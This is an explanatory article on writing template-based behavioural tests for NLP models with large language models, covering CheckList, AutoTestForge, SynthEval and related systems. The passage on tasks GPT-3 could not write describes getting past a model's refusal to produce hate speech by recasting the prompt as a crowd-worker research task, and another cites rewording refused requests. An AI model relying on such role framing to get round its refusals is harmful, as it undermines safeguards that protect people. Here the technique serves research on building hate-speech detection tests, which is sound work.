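# Writing Template Tests for NLP Models with Large Language Models

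## What template tests are and where a language model comes in

A template test checks a natural language processing (NLP) model, a program that classifies text, answers questions about it or writes more of it. The tester writes a sentence pattern with gaps and lists the words that may fill each gap, and a computer produces every combination. Because the pattern fixes the right answer in advance, the tester can run hundreds of short sentences through the model and count the mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a general testing method built around such patterns, in which people did nearly all the writing. Since 2022, researchers have given more and more of that writing to large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text generators behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

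### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Developers usually evaluate an NLP model by training it on part of a dataset with known answers and reporting the share of the remaining, held-out examples that it gets right. Ribeiro and colleagues criticized this method because held-out examples tend to contain the same biases as the training examples, so a model can score well by exploiting a quirk of the dataset. They also objected that a single score doesn't show where the errors are. If a construction appears in 1% of the held-out sentences, a model that gets it wrong every time loses only one percentage point of accuracy, which is easy to miss.

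In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative. It was a version of RoBERTa, an open language model from 2019, with further training on 15 sentiment datasets. It scored 92.4% on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, and correctly labelled every sentence of the form "This book is not awful". But when the reversal came in a second sentence, as in "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong.", its accuracy fell to 10.17%, far below chance. Zhao and colleagues guess that film critics more often change their minds from praise to blame than from blame to praise, which would make sentences like this rare in the training data. They would then be rare in the held-out data too.

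### The CheckList method

Software engineers have long used black-box testing, also called behavioural testing, on programs whose internal workings they cannot or do not want to inspect. The tester feeds in inputs and compares the outputs with what the program should produce. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to NLP. It is practical partly because it works on a commercial model behind a paid interface, and the same tests run unchanged on any competing model.

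CheckList arranges tests in a grid. Each row is a capability, or skill, to test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with, including vocabulary, negation, tolerance of typos, the order of events and fairness. The three columns are types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs, each with a label, the correct answer. "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral. An invariance test takes an existing text and changes something that ought to make no difference: swap "Cuba" for "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, and the predicted sentiment should stay the same. For a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should push the output a known way, or at least not the opposite way. Add "You are lame." to the tweet, and the sentiment should not become more positive. (CheckList allows the score to drift by 0.1 before it counts a failure.)

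Only the minimum functionality test needs a label for each input. The other two compare two outputs of the same model, so they run on any text that comes to hand. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces it to a 1998 proposal for getting round the "oracle problem", the difficulty of knowing whether an output is right. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a test as an implication between two relations:

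Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the model, Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the relation between the outputs. In the airline example, Rᵢ holds when x₂ is x₁ with a different place name, and Rₒ holds when the two predictions match. The tester records a failure whenever Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not.

Tests that don't use labels can miss wrong answers. For example, a model that answers "positive" to every input passes every invariance test. Cho and colleagues measured how often tests miss wrong answers by running about 560,000 of them on labeled datasets. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong. The researchers also examined a sample of violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults.

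Templates matter most for minimum functionality tests, where the tester writes sentences from scratch and so has to supply the labels as well.

### Sixty cases from one pattern

CheckList's own example for negation is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." This is a template, a sentence pattern with slots, and the slots are the three names in braces. Each slot has a pool, the list of words or phrases that may fill it. Suppose the pools are these:

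- {NEGATION}: didn't, don't, can't say I
- {POS_VERB}: love, like, enjoy, recommend
- {THING}: food, flight, service, seat, crew

The computer takes the Cartesian product of the pools, which is every way of picking one entry from each. That gives 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I recommend the crew". All 60 negate a positive verb, so the tester can label them all negative with a single decision.

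A test case is one sentence with its label. A test suite is a collection of test cases that the tester uses together, and the tested model is the model whose behaviour the suite is meant to measure. The failure rate is the share of test cases on which the tested model does not give the expected answer, so 45 wrong answers out of 60 make a failure rate of 75%. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the failure rate under the name "error detection rate", while *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) reports a pass rate, which is one minus the failure rate.

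Twelve pool entries have produced 60 labelled sentences, and each added slot multiplies the total by the number of entries in its pool. Xing and colleagues illustrate their terms with a six-slot template that yields 864 sentences from 21 pool entries.

Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose "regret" replaces "recommend" in the verb pool. Then 3 × 5 = 15 of the 60 cases look like "I didn't regret the flight", which is labelled negative even though it isn't a complaint. This mistake is plausible because when Ribeiro and colleagues had a small language model suggest words for the gap in "I really ___ the flight", it returned "regret" alongside "enjoyed", "liked" and "loved", and the user had to sort them.

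This one bad word distorts the failure rates of both good and bad models. A model that understands every sentence fails the 15 spoiled cases, so its failure rate is 25% instead of zero. A model that ignores negation and judges by the verb alone fails the 45 sound cases, but it passes the 15 spoiled ones because it takes "regret" as negative. Its failure rate is therefore 75% instead of 100%, and the gap between the two models shrinks from 100 percentage points to 50.

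In general, an entry from a pool of n appears in 1/n of the cases, so an error in the shortest pool affects the most cases. If "couldn't help but" were one of the three entries in {NEGATION}, it would spoil 20 of the 60 sentences. Someone writing the sentences by hand would have to make 20 separate mistakes to spoil as many.

Test cases with a wrong expected answer are usually called label noise. Inherited label errors also occur outside small sentiment tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes mistakes in well-known source datasets that reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants, because the later builders assumed the original labels were correct.

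### What the tests found

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests in November 2019 on commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two research models they had trained further on SST-2. Google's service failed 76.4% of the cases made from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." and CheckList's own pools. The table gives failure rates for four other tests.

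| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Minimum functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

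The first two rows both concern negation, yet Microsoft's service goes from 18.8% on the first to 100% on the second. "Handles negation" is evidently too coarse a description of what a model can do, and templates let the tester vary one construction at a time. The BERT column shows problems that held-out accuracy can miss. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain some negation, and BERT got 91.5% of those right, so anyone checking negation on that data would have concluded that BERT handled it well.

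The products behind these results have long since changed, but models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation such as "not" or "never" into questions from six benchmarks. Among questions they had answered correctly in the original form, the eight models repeated the original answer in 37–71% of cases, for instance "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures do not extend the table above, because they measure question answering rather than sentiment, and hardly anyone asks such questions in earnest. They do suggest that a tester in 2026 should still include negation.

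### The jobs a language model can take over

Building a suite of template tests involves five steps: naming the behaviour to test, writing the template, filling the slots, assigning the label and checking the result. Here, "the generator" means a language model that writes templates, slot entries or whole test cases, as distinct from the model being tested. Published systems differ in how much of the work they automate. Zhao and colleagues use an LLM to write sentences and pick out the hard ones but leave the templates to people, while Xing and colleagues automate almost everything.

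A language model's suggestions are perhaps most welcome when naming the behaviours to test, since people run out of ideas. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) started from CheckList sentences about personal identity and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, propose more. It soon produced "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's service classed as negative, although the commercial services had shown no such faults on the original sentences. But there is no complete list of behaviours to check the suggestions against, so a generator can leave out a whole kind of fault without the suite showing the gap. Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022) warn in *TestAug* that when a model passes every test, the suite may simply be too weak to reveal its bugs.

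A generator that writes the template can produce fluent sentences that lack the property the tester wanted, and an error in the template affects every case made from it rather than one block of cases. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a short description of the behaviour and three examples to imitate from an existing test suite, which they called seeds. For a test in which the speaker expects something bad and finds it neutral, GPT-3 wrote "This food isn't bad, but I wasn't expecting much," in which the first half is not negative and the second is not neutral. Their system then turns generated sentences back into templates, so an unsuitable sentence that gets past the checks will produce many unsuitable test cases.

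Filling the slots with a language model brings the "regret" problem. It may also make the tests easier for that model than for others, because a model tends to supply words to which it assigns high probability. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) avoids this by taking its slot entries from an outside dataset, so the tests do not depend on any model under test. Its templates have two slots, one for a programming language and one for a task, and check whether LLMs open and close blocks of code correctly in Markdown, a simple formatting language.

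To assign a label, the generator has to perform the task being tested, so it is liable to fail on the same hard sentences as the tested model. The results of Yoon and colleagues make this a real concern for negation. If the generator is also the model being tested, it may even mark its own mistakes as correct. This is a form of self-bias, the advantage a model has on tests it helped to write, label or score. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave "Joe isn't at the party" and "Joe is at the party" as a pair in which the first sentence implies the second. People make mistakes with negation too. Racharak and colleagues define a negation test in which the answer should flip, but their example changes "common" to "not uncommon" in a yes/no question, which means much the same and should leave the answer unchanged.

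A validity filter is any step that removes malformed or wrongly labelled cases. It can be a person, a trained classifier or a vote among several models. Yang and colleagues train a classifier on human judgements, while Xing and colleagues have models vote on each label. An automatic checker can have the same weaknesses as the generator and so miss its errors. It can also report faults that are not there. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) reworded requests that two commercial LLMs had refused, and used automatic classifiers to detect when the models complied with the reworded versions. The classifiers flagged 312 apparent failures. People reviewed all of them and confirmed 19.

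## Getting templates from a language model

A tester can ask a language model for finished templates, or ask it for ordinary sentences and turn those into templates. Asking for templates is quicker, because one request can return the pattern, the pools and the label. It suits a tester who already knows which behaviour to test. Starting from sentences takes more work, but it can produce constructions nobody had thought to test.

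A language model is useful here because it can produce many templates for the same behaviour. *BTC-SAM* (2025), a system that tests sentiment models for social bias, uses whole sentences written by a model instead of templates. It cites earlier work in which rewording a template slightly, without changing its meaning, considerably changed the measured bias. If wording matters that much, a failure rate from one template partly reflects its phrasing. With ten phrasings, a tester can at least see how much the failure rate varies.

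### Asking for templates directly

Xing and colleagues built their system, AutoTestForge, around the direct request. They make it in two rounds. The model first writes descriptions, each a one-line account of a sentence structure, and then writes three templates for each description. The prompts have four parts:

- **Background.** The model gets a role (in the second round, "a linguist and film critic"), a task such as sentiment analysis, and a kind of text to imitate, such as film reviews.
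- **Definitions.** This part explains what the researchers mean by description, template, label, pool and example.
- **Guidance.** Here they state the label that every sentence must have, ask for templates that will expose defects, and set a standard of fluency.
- **Output format.** The model must answer in JSON, a plain-text format with named fields, so that a program can pass the templates to CheckList for filling.

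Xing and colleagues illustrate the terms with this case:

**Description:** a negative sentence in which the speaker negates a positive word, with a neutral phrase in between

**Label:** 0 (negative)

**Template:** {neg}, given {neutral}, that {i} {pos_verb_present} {the} {air_noun}.

| Slot | Pool |
|---|---|
| {neg} | I can't say; I don't think; I wouldn't say |
| {neutral} | my history with airplanes; that I am from Brazil |
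| {i} | we; I |
| {pos_verb_present} | admire; appreciate; enjoy; like; love; recommend; value; welcome |
| {the} | that; the; this |
| {air_noun} | pilot; flight; seat |

One filling is "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight." Others are odder, such as "I can't say, given my history with airplanes, that we welcome this seat," but all 864 negate a positive verb. This pattern is harder for a model to follow than it looks. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same description in 2022, only 65.3% of the resulting sentences were valid, the lowest share among their 11 sentiment descriptions.

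Xing and colleagues try to prevent such failures through the guidance in their prompts. Their first-round prompt requires each description to involve at least one of five skills: the order of events, negation, pronouns and other words that refer back, who did what to whom, and logic. The second-round prompt ends by repeating the demand for negative emotion four times in a row. It also requires one filled-in example per template so that the model can check that the words fit together, but one example is a weak check on a template with 864 fillings.

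The published prompts contain mistakes. In the worked example, the template has a slot called "thing" but the matching pool is called "stuff". If the language model copies this mismatch, the program cannot fill the template. The example's filled-in sentence, "I hate everything", also contains a word that is in no pool. The request for descriptions asks for negative sentences that a model might wrongly take as negative, where the researchers presumably meant positive. A capable language model may guess the intention, but anyone reusing the prompts should correct them.

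Xing and colleagues also have the model score its own templates for fluency and naturalness, and return only those that reach 9.5 out of 10. They don't report whether the templates that pass are better than those that fail. There is reason to doubt it, since the model is given the threshold and can meet it by giving a high score to whatever it has written. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 200 test questions for relevance on a ten-point scale, with a pass mark of 8, and gave 190 of them a 10, so at least 95% passed.

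Other language models can catch some faulty templates, but they miss others. In *EngTrace* (2025), three language models screened a benchmark of 150 templates for engineering problems, and 147 passed after the researchers revised the ones that were flagged. In the first round of human review, a majority of the experts rejected 15 of those 147. A stricter automatic screen would reject more sound items, and these tend to be the ones that models find hard. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) found this pattern for pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

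AutoTestForge has three modes, which differ in how much people write. In Human & Human, people write both the descriptions and the templates. In Human & AI, people write the descriptions and a model writes the templates. In AI & AI, a model writes both. Xing and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B as generators. Each mode had six descriptions for each label and three templates for each description, which makes 36 templates for a task with two labels.

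The middle mode seems most useful for a tester with particular worries about a model, because the tester decides what to test and the language model supplies the phrasings.

For the human mode, Xing and colleagues reused descriptions and templates from Yang and colleagues' TestAug instead of asking experts to write new ones, and removed some cases after finding inconsistent labels. The sentiment templates from TestAug are about airlines, while the published prompt is for film reviews. Any difference in sentiment results between the modes could therefore come from the subject as well as from whether a person or a model wrote the templates, particularly as the sentiment models under test were trained on film reviews.

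### Starting from seeds

Yang and colleagues had GPT-3 imitate the seed sentences rather than write templates, then compared the new sentences with the seeds to identify the slots.

Their prompt is short. It opens with the description of the test, for example "A negative sentiment sentence with negated positive word." Below that come the three seeds, picked at random, each on its own line after a dash and inside curly brackets:

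- { No one admires the seat. }
- { No one enjoys that pilot. }
- { No one appreciates that airline. }

GPT-3 then continues the list. The brackets here only mark where a sentence begins and ends. Without them, GPT-3 tended to write long sentences that did not resemble the seeds. It was also less likely to produce a properly formed pair for tasks that need two sentences per case, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

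One of the continuations was "No one appreciates that air traffic controller." Turning it into a template takes four steps.

1. The program looks up where the seeds came from. "No one appreciates that airline" is a filling of "No one {pos_verb_present}s {the} {air_noun}.", so "appreciates", "that" and "airline" each belong to a known slot.
2. It searches the new sentence for those words and finds "appreciates" and "that".
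3. It keeps only nouns, verbs and adjectives, because swapping small words such as "that" in a new position often produces nonsense. This leaves "appreciates".
4. It puts the slot back, which gives "No one {pos_verb_present}s that air traffic controller.", and fills it from the old pool.

With the eight verbs in the airline example above, the new template yields eight sentences. Everything GPT-3 wrote, here the air traffic controller, stays fixed, and only the words from the pool a person had already supplied vary. So the method adds new sentence frames but no new pool entries.

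The matching also ignores how a word is used. In "That customer service was not fun", the program matched "service" to its list of airline nouns and produced the template "That customer {air_noun} was not fun." The sentence no longer makes sense when the slot is filled with "pilot" or "seat", because "customer service" is a single expression. Yang and colleagues list this template among their examples without comment. Testers using this method should fill each recovered template with every word in the pool at least once and read the results.

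A current model can do the matching when instructed to. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a set of mathematics questions in several languages, uses a prompt containing an English template and an ordinary sentence in another language. The model must mark the names and numbers in that sentence that correspond to the English slots, without rewording anything. Names can differ between the languages ("James" in English might be "Jacques" in French), and a search for repeated words would miss those slots. The prompt tells the model to match the names by position.

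### The tasks GPT-3 could not write

Yang and colleagues left out extractive question answering, in which the answer is a stretch of a given passage, because GPT-3 had trouble producing a passage, a question and an answer that were all correct together. It also had trouble with logic and arithmetic. In their third task, natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, they dropped other skills for which fewer than 80% of GPT-3's cases were valid. They also left out hate speech because GPT-3 would not generate it.

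Newer models can do all of this, though researchers usually have people check the output. Models refused because of policy more than inability, and changing the prompt was enough to get past the refusals. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, with a prompt saying it was a crowd worker writing messages for a research project on hate speech. The model wrote test messages about all the target groups in HateCheck, an earlier test suite built from templates. Another model then checked the messages.

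For question answering, the best evidence comes from a task in which people supplied the passages. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) tests whether models understand indirect and joking comments on Chinese websites. Eight language models wrote two questions for each of 3,200 exchanges, and each question had to test a real difficulty of interpretation. Reviewers removed 1,660 of the 6,395 questions they could analyse, or 26%. Keeping 74% is a good yield, but Yang and colleagues needed GPT-3 to invent the text, the question and the answer at once, which is harder than writing a question about a given text.

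Some published tests still contain mismatches among the three parts. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an item in an Icelandic question-answering set that pairs an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal with a question about the parents of Sigurjón Nordal. The article never mentions him, and the answer given is Salvör's parents. For another Icelandic set, a language model wrote the questions and answers and people then corrected them. That set was much better but still had errors.

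Researchers still use seed examples to generate logic problems. For *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), people wrote or collected a few examples of each of ten patterns of inference, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 30 more for each. Annotators trained in logic picked the 20 that best represented the pattern, and if they could not find 20, the model wrote more. This shows that a 2026 model can supply enough usable logic problems, but not how many of the rest were wrong, since the annotators were choosing the most typical cases and may have passed over sound ones.

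Letting a program change the logic is safer than letting the language model do it. *LGMT* (2026) stores each problem as premises and a conclusion, in both English and first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about objects and their properties. The *LGMT* tool changes the formulas by fixed rules and then translates them back into English. If a problem exists only in English, the tool uses a language model to translate it into formulas and checks that they are well formed. A well-formed formula can still be a wrong translation, so it is worth having a person check the translation too.

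The use of language models to write templates has gone furthest in arithmetic. According to *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026), GPT-4 wrote all 7,473 templates in TemplateGSM, a 2024 collection that produces about 7.47 million school mathematics problems. In one template, someone sells a number of items to friends in April and another number in May, and the names, places, items and quantities are slots. Each problem comes with a solution that a program can verify, so nobody has to rely on a language model's arithmetic. The program can still fail to match the story, for instance by adding where the text requires subtraction.

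An arithmetic template therefore needs more than a sentence and some pools. *LPDS* (2026) describes GSM-Symbolic, another collection built from school problems, whose 100 templates each specify the variables, the constraints on them and a step-by-step solution. The constraints rule out fillings that are fine as English but arithmetically impossible, such as giving away nine apples out of six. A tester asking a model for such templates should ask for the constraints explicitly.

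### Finding patterns in generated sentences

All these methods start with a person or a model naming the pattern to test. In SynthEval, Zhao and colleagues put that step last. People look for patterns only among generated sentences on which the tested model and a language model disagree.

For sentiment, the researchers took 100,000 sentences from a collection of film reviews and picked five words from each to start a new sentence. Llama 2 7B, a small open model released by Meta in 2023, generated the continuations. The researchers sampled from all possible next words, including unlikely ones, to make the sentences more varied. The model did not mark where a sentence ended, so they used a separate program to extract the first one.

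None of these sentences has a label. To find the difficult ones, Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 2 four labelled examples and had it classify the sentences too, as a reference model. They then calculated, for each sentence x,

d(x) = |P_T(y | x) − P_R(y | x)|

where y is the label the tested model considers most likely, P_T is the probability that the tested model gives to that label, and P_R is the probability that the reference model gives to it. Suppose the tested model is 95% sure that a sentence is negative and the reference model puts the chance at 10%. The difference is 0.85, which would put the sentence near the top of the list. The researchers kept the 10,000 sentences with the largest differences.

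People then counted the most frequent short phrases among the 10,000, looked for errors that recurred with the same phrase, and read the sentences with the largest gaps one by one. When they saw a likely cause, they wrote a simpler sentence with the same feature, replaced its nouns and adjectives with slots, and tested the model on every way of filling them. Because a person had written the template, its label no longer depended on the reference model.

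This produced 12 patterns for sentiment: six kinds of negation, two in which the speaker takes back an earlier opinion, two comparisons and two set phrases. Most patterns had a positive and a negative version. The table gives the accuracy of the RoBERTa model described earlier and DistilBERT, a smaller model, on some of the patterns.

| Template | Label | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't think this {NOUN} is {NEG ADJ}. | positive | 46.92% | 70.52% |
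| It isn't true that this {NOUN} isn't {POS ADJ}. | positive | 0.00% | 76.87% |
| I thought this {NOUN} was {NEG ADJ}. {REVISION} | positive | 2.78% | 10.17% |
| I thought this {NOUN} was {POS ADJ}. {REVISION} | negative | 44.84% | 57.29% |
| I was blown away by this {NOUN}. | positive | 0.00% | 98.80% |
| This {NOUN} is a perfect little atrocity. | negative | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At the front of their paper, Zhao and colleagues report that RoBERTa's accuracy falls from 92.4% on a whole benchmark to 10.17% on the third template here. This is a real and large weakness, since the template has 12,699 fillings, made from 83 nouns, 17 adjectives and nine ways of saying "I was wrong". But the researchers looked for templates that the models fail, so the figure doesn't show how well RoBERTa handles sentences in general. It handled most of the other patterns well and scored below 50% on only three of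 the 12.

The paper also reports some of its numbers carelessly. In describing the method, it says RoBERTa fails on 3,731 of 4,814 sentences from the same kind of template, which would be an accuracy of 22.5%. The text describes both models as highly accurate when the speaker goes from praise to blame, but the table lists their accuracies as 57.29% and 44.84%, close to guessing. RoBERTa is still far more accurate in that direction than in the other, so the main point holds.

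A more basic weakness is the reference model. Llama 2 scored 93.0% on the SST-2 benchmark, hardly better than RoBERTa's 92.4%. There are only two labels, so when the models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Their error rates are 7.0% and 7.6%, so the share of sentences that only RoBERTa gets wrong is just 0.6 percentage points larger than the share that only Llama 2 gets wrong. If the models shared no errors, RoBERTa would be wrong in 52% of their disagreements. If they shared errors on 5% of the sentences, it would be wrong in 57%.

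The list that people had to read probably contained many sentences that RoBERTa had classified correctly, although the generated sentences are not from SST-2 and the largest gaps may be more informative than the average one. The list would also have left out sentences that both models got wrong. The situation was somewhat better for the second task, toxic language, where Llama 2 scored 83.0% and the RoBERTa model for that task scored 77.6%. A stronger reference model would help with both problems, and many are available in 2026.

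For toxic language, the researchers found eight patterns, one of them by accident. Llama 2 sometimes ended a sentence with a string of random characters, which gave them the idea of adding such strings to plainly toxic sentences. RoBERTa recognised all of the sentences as toxic when ten characters were added, but only 5.85% when 60 to 70 were added. In another pattern, RoBERTa wrongly classed most sentences of the form "This {NOUN} is {NEG ADJ}", such as "This book is awful", as toxic, which would matter to anyone moderating reviews.

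Zhao and colleagues could not turn every failure they saw in the generated sentences into a template. DistilBERT classified an ironic remark about a film's casting as praise, and the toxicity models missed insults phrased as similes. They found no pattern that would reproduce either problem with other words in the slots. A tester can keep sentences like these as individual cases and label them by hand.

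### Starting from a corpus

If the tested model will work on one kind of text, testers can start from examples of that text. *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2024) does this with Amazon customer reviews of books, music, videos, toys and mobile apps. The method produces test cases without slots, so a tester who wanted templates would have to add slots afterwards.

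They first converted 32,847 reviews into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering program then divided the reviews into five groups, which closely matched the five product categories. They chose ten representative reviews from each group, keeping the group's ratio of positive to negative reviews.

Choosing the most typical reviews would have given them near-copies of "Five stars, great album". To avoid this they used maximal marginal relevance, a rule that picks each new document D by maximizing

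(1 − λ) · Sim(D, Q) − λ · max Sim(D, S)

Q stands for the topic of the group, and S ranges over the reviews already chosen. The first term raises a review's score for being typical, and the second lowers it for resembling a review already chosen. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally. A review with a similarity of 0.9 to the topic and 0.9 to an earlier choice then scores 0, while one with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.2 and is chosen instead.

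Llama 2 7B then turned each of the 50 chosen reviews into about four one-sentence reviews, each with a short topic. For instance, a long complaint about a toy set led to "Tiny box for the price! Not worth it." under the topic "Disappointment with size". The prompt included a worked example that the model had produced from another review. Li and colleagues found that this example needed the same label as the new review, because a negative example could make the sentences written from a positive review more negative.

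One pass produced about 200 cases. Three passes, after duplicates were removed, produced 558 cases from the training reviews and 474 from the test reviews. Adding five paraphrases of each case brought the totals to 3,304 and 2,825.

At first each sentence inherited the label of its source review, which mislabels some sentences when the review is mixed. "The toy has good quality, but the price is too high" counts as negative, yet a sentence drawn from it might only praise the quality. So the researchers had Llama 2 relabel the sentences, checked its labels by hand, and found ten mistakes, mostly in sentences with mixed sentiment. They removed the ambiguous cases, which makes the suite cleaner but also removes a kind of sentence that classifiers are likely to get wrong.

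The model also added details that were not in the reviews. One short review described a game as more fun than other free games and a personal favourite. The sentences Llama 2 produced from it praised an intuitive interface and the pleasure of trying different strategies. Their sentiment is right, but they are a less faithful sample of what customers write than the method is meant to produce.

Li and colleagues tested four classifiers on the results. The table shows their accuracy on the held-out reviews and on the cases drawn from those reviews. The first two classifiers use weighted word counts.

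| Classifier | Held-out reviews | Generated cases | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.83% | 86.44% | 82.44% |
| LightGBM | 91.66% | 80.30% | 74.73% |
| DistilBERT | 95.18% | 94.28% | 94.09% |
| BERT | 95.83% | 95.97% | 95.79% |

The suite separates the word-count models from the other two much more sharply than held-out accuracy does. It revealed nothing new about BERT, whose three figures are almost the same. On the cases from the training reviews, BERT's accuracy varied only between 96.50% and 97.53% across topics. This is expected from a method that selects typical reviews and prompts for simple sentences about them, since a construction that is rare in the corpus will also be rare in the tests. Li and colleagues name harder tests as one of their next aims.

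A single run of 200 cases is also too small to rely on. Logistic regression scored 82.20% on one set drawn from the training reviews and 92.70% on another, though only the random seed had changed.

Clustering is probably most useful for choosing what the templates are about. A tester could take topics and vocabulary from the reviews, such as box sizes and apps that crash, and combine them with constructions that were difficult for models in SynthEval or CheckList.

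### Slots in the prompt

Another option is to put the slots in the prompt instead of the test sentence. *STELLAR* (2026) tests applications built on language models, including one that answers questions about navigation. It describes each test by a list of features, such as the kind of place the user is looking for and how politely the user asks. A program inserts the chosen features and some examples from a database into a prompt, and a language model then writes the user's question.

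Rules remove combinations that make no sense. For example, a request for a car repair shop cannot include a type of food, and the system avoids asking for a question that is both polite and very blunt. CheckList has no such rules and combines every entry in each pool with every entry in the others. A rule of this kind would have prevented the sentence "That customer pilot was not fun."

The model writes each question separately, so a clumsy phrase spoils one case instead of a whole block. But this also means the tester can't confirm the labels of hundreds of cases by reading one template. A model asked for a polite question about car repair may write a rude one, so somebody has to check each question.

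## Filling the slots and multiplying the cases

A tester can fill a template with words from handmade lists or with a language model's suggestions, or have a model rewrite the whole sentence. Giving the model more freedom makes the sentences more varied but their labels less certain.

### Lists made by hand

CheckList comes with lists of first names, cities, countries, nationalities, religions and other common fillings, and testers add their own for the task. The label is fairly reliable if someone has considered each word in the sentence where it will appear. Wrong labels usually arise when testers reuse a list in another template, which CheckList makes easy. For example, a list of positive adjectives written for "The tickets were {POS_ADJ}" might include "cheap", which would turn "The seats felt {POS_ADJ}" into a complaint.

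### Suggestions from a masked language model

A masked language model learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. CheckList used one, RoBERTa, to suggest words for the gap in "I really {mask} the flight". A person has to sort the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral lists, because "loved" and "regret" both fit the gap.

The suggested words don't need sorting for every slot. In "This is a good {mask}", the word "good" already determines the sentiment, so Ribeiro and colleagues could use the suggested nouns as they were. A sensible rule is to check the model's suggestions only for slots that affect the label. CheckList can also combine RoBERTa with WordNet, a database of relations between English words, to find synonyms that fit a given sentence.

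Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Models*, automated the checking. Their system, ALiCT, builds its tests from labelled sentences in existing datasets and then inserts extra words. It finds places for them by comparing the sentence's grammar with that of a large corpus, and BERT suggests the words. Each suggestion must pass three checks:

- It must be the part of speech that the grammar calls for.
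- It must be neutral, according to a dictionary of word sentiment.
- The longer sentence must still meet the conditions of the test, such as having fewer than ten words.

ALiCT also doesn't change any part of the sentence that creates the behaviour under test, such as an added "but it wasn't". BERT suggested six words to follow the fragment "Or both", and only "ways" and "things" passed.

Eight graduate students then judged 384 of the original sentiment sentences and 384 expanded ones. They agreed with ALiCT's label for 86.2% of the originals and 85.9% of the expanded sentences. Adding words therefore made the labels hardly any less reliable, although the students disagreed with about one in seven even before expansion. Because the method accepts only neutral words, it can't supply the positive verbs for a slot like {POS_VERB}.

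### Pools and sentences written by an LLM

An LLM can follow instructions, so a tester can ask it for verbs of praise that suit the template. AutoTestForge gets its pools from an LLM.

The example in the prompt by Xing and colleagues has a faulty pool containing "me", "him", "she", "mary" and "them". No ordinary slot in an English sentence takes both "him" and "she", so some of the fillings would be ungrammatical. Testers should read each pool entry inside the sentence, because "she" looks fine in a list of people.

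If the LLM writes the whole sentence, as in *STELLAR*, it can adjust the grammar to suit each new word, but it may drop a required word. For example, a model asked to rewrite "I didn't love the food" might produce "The food was fine", which has no negation and arguably no complaint. A program can check that a required word is still there, but not that the label is still correct.

### How AutoTestForge multiplies its cases

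AutoTestForge uses an LLM for the pools and a masked model to produce more cases. The expansion has four steps:

1. CheckList fills each template to produce 500 sentences.
2. The system draws 20% of them at random, which is 100 sentences.
3. It picks five words at random in each sentence and replaces them with masks.
4. RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of RoBERTa, produces ten new sentences from each masked version.

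Xing and colleagues don't specify whether the system masks the five words together or one at a time. Masking them together would give 1,000 new sentences per template, and masking them separately would give 5,000. Separate masking seems more likely, because "I didn't love the food" has only five words and masking them all would leave no context for choosing replacements. In that case, 36 templates could yield 18,000 original sentences and 180,000 new ones before any filtering. Most would be near-copies of one another, so a tester would learn much less from them than from the same number of distinct sentences.

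Masking words at random is risky because some words determine the label. In "I didn't love the food", which is labeled negative, RoBERTa might replace "didn't" with "really" or "love" with "hate", and the new sentence would keep the negative label. ALiCT protects such words. Xing and colleagues describe no similar protection and rely on a later vote among five models to catch the mistakes.

### Substitutions, personal details and typos

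AutoTestForge then makes three kinds of variant from the cases it has kept.

**Word substitution.** The system replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with synonyms, more general words or more specific ones.

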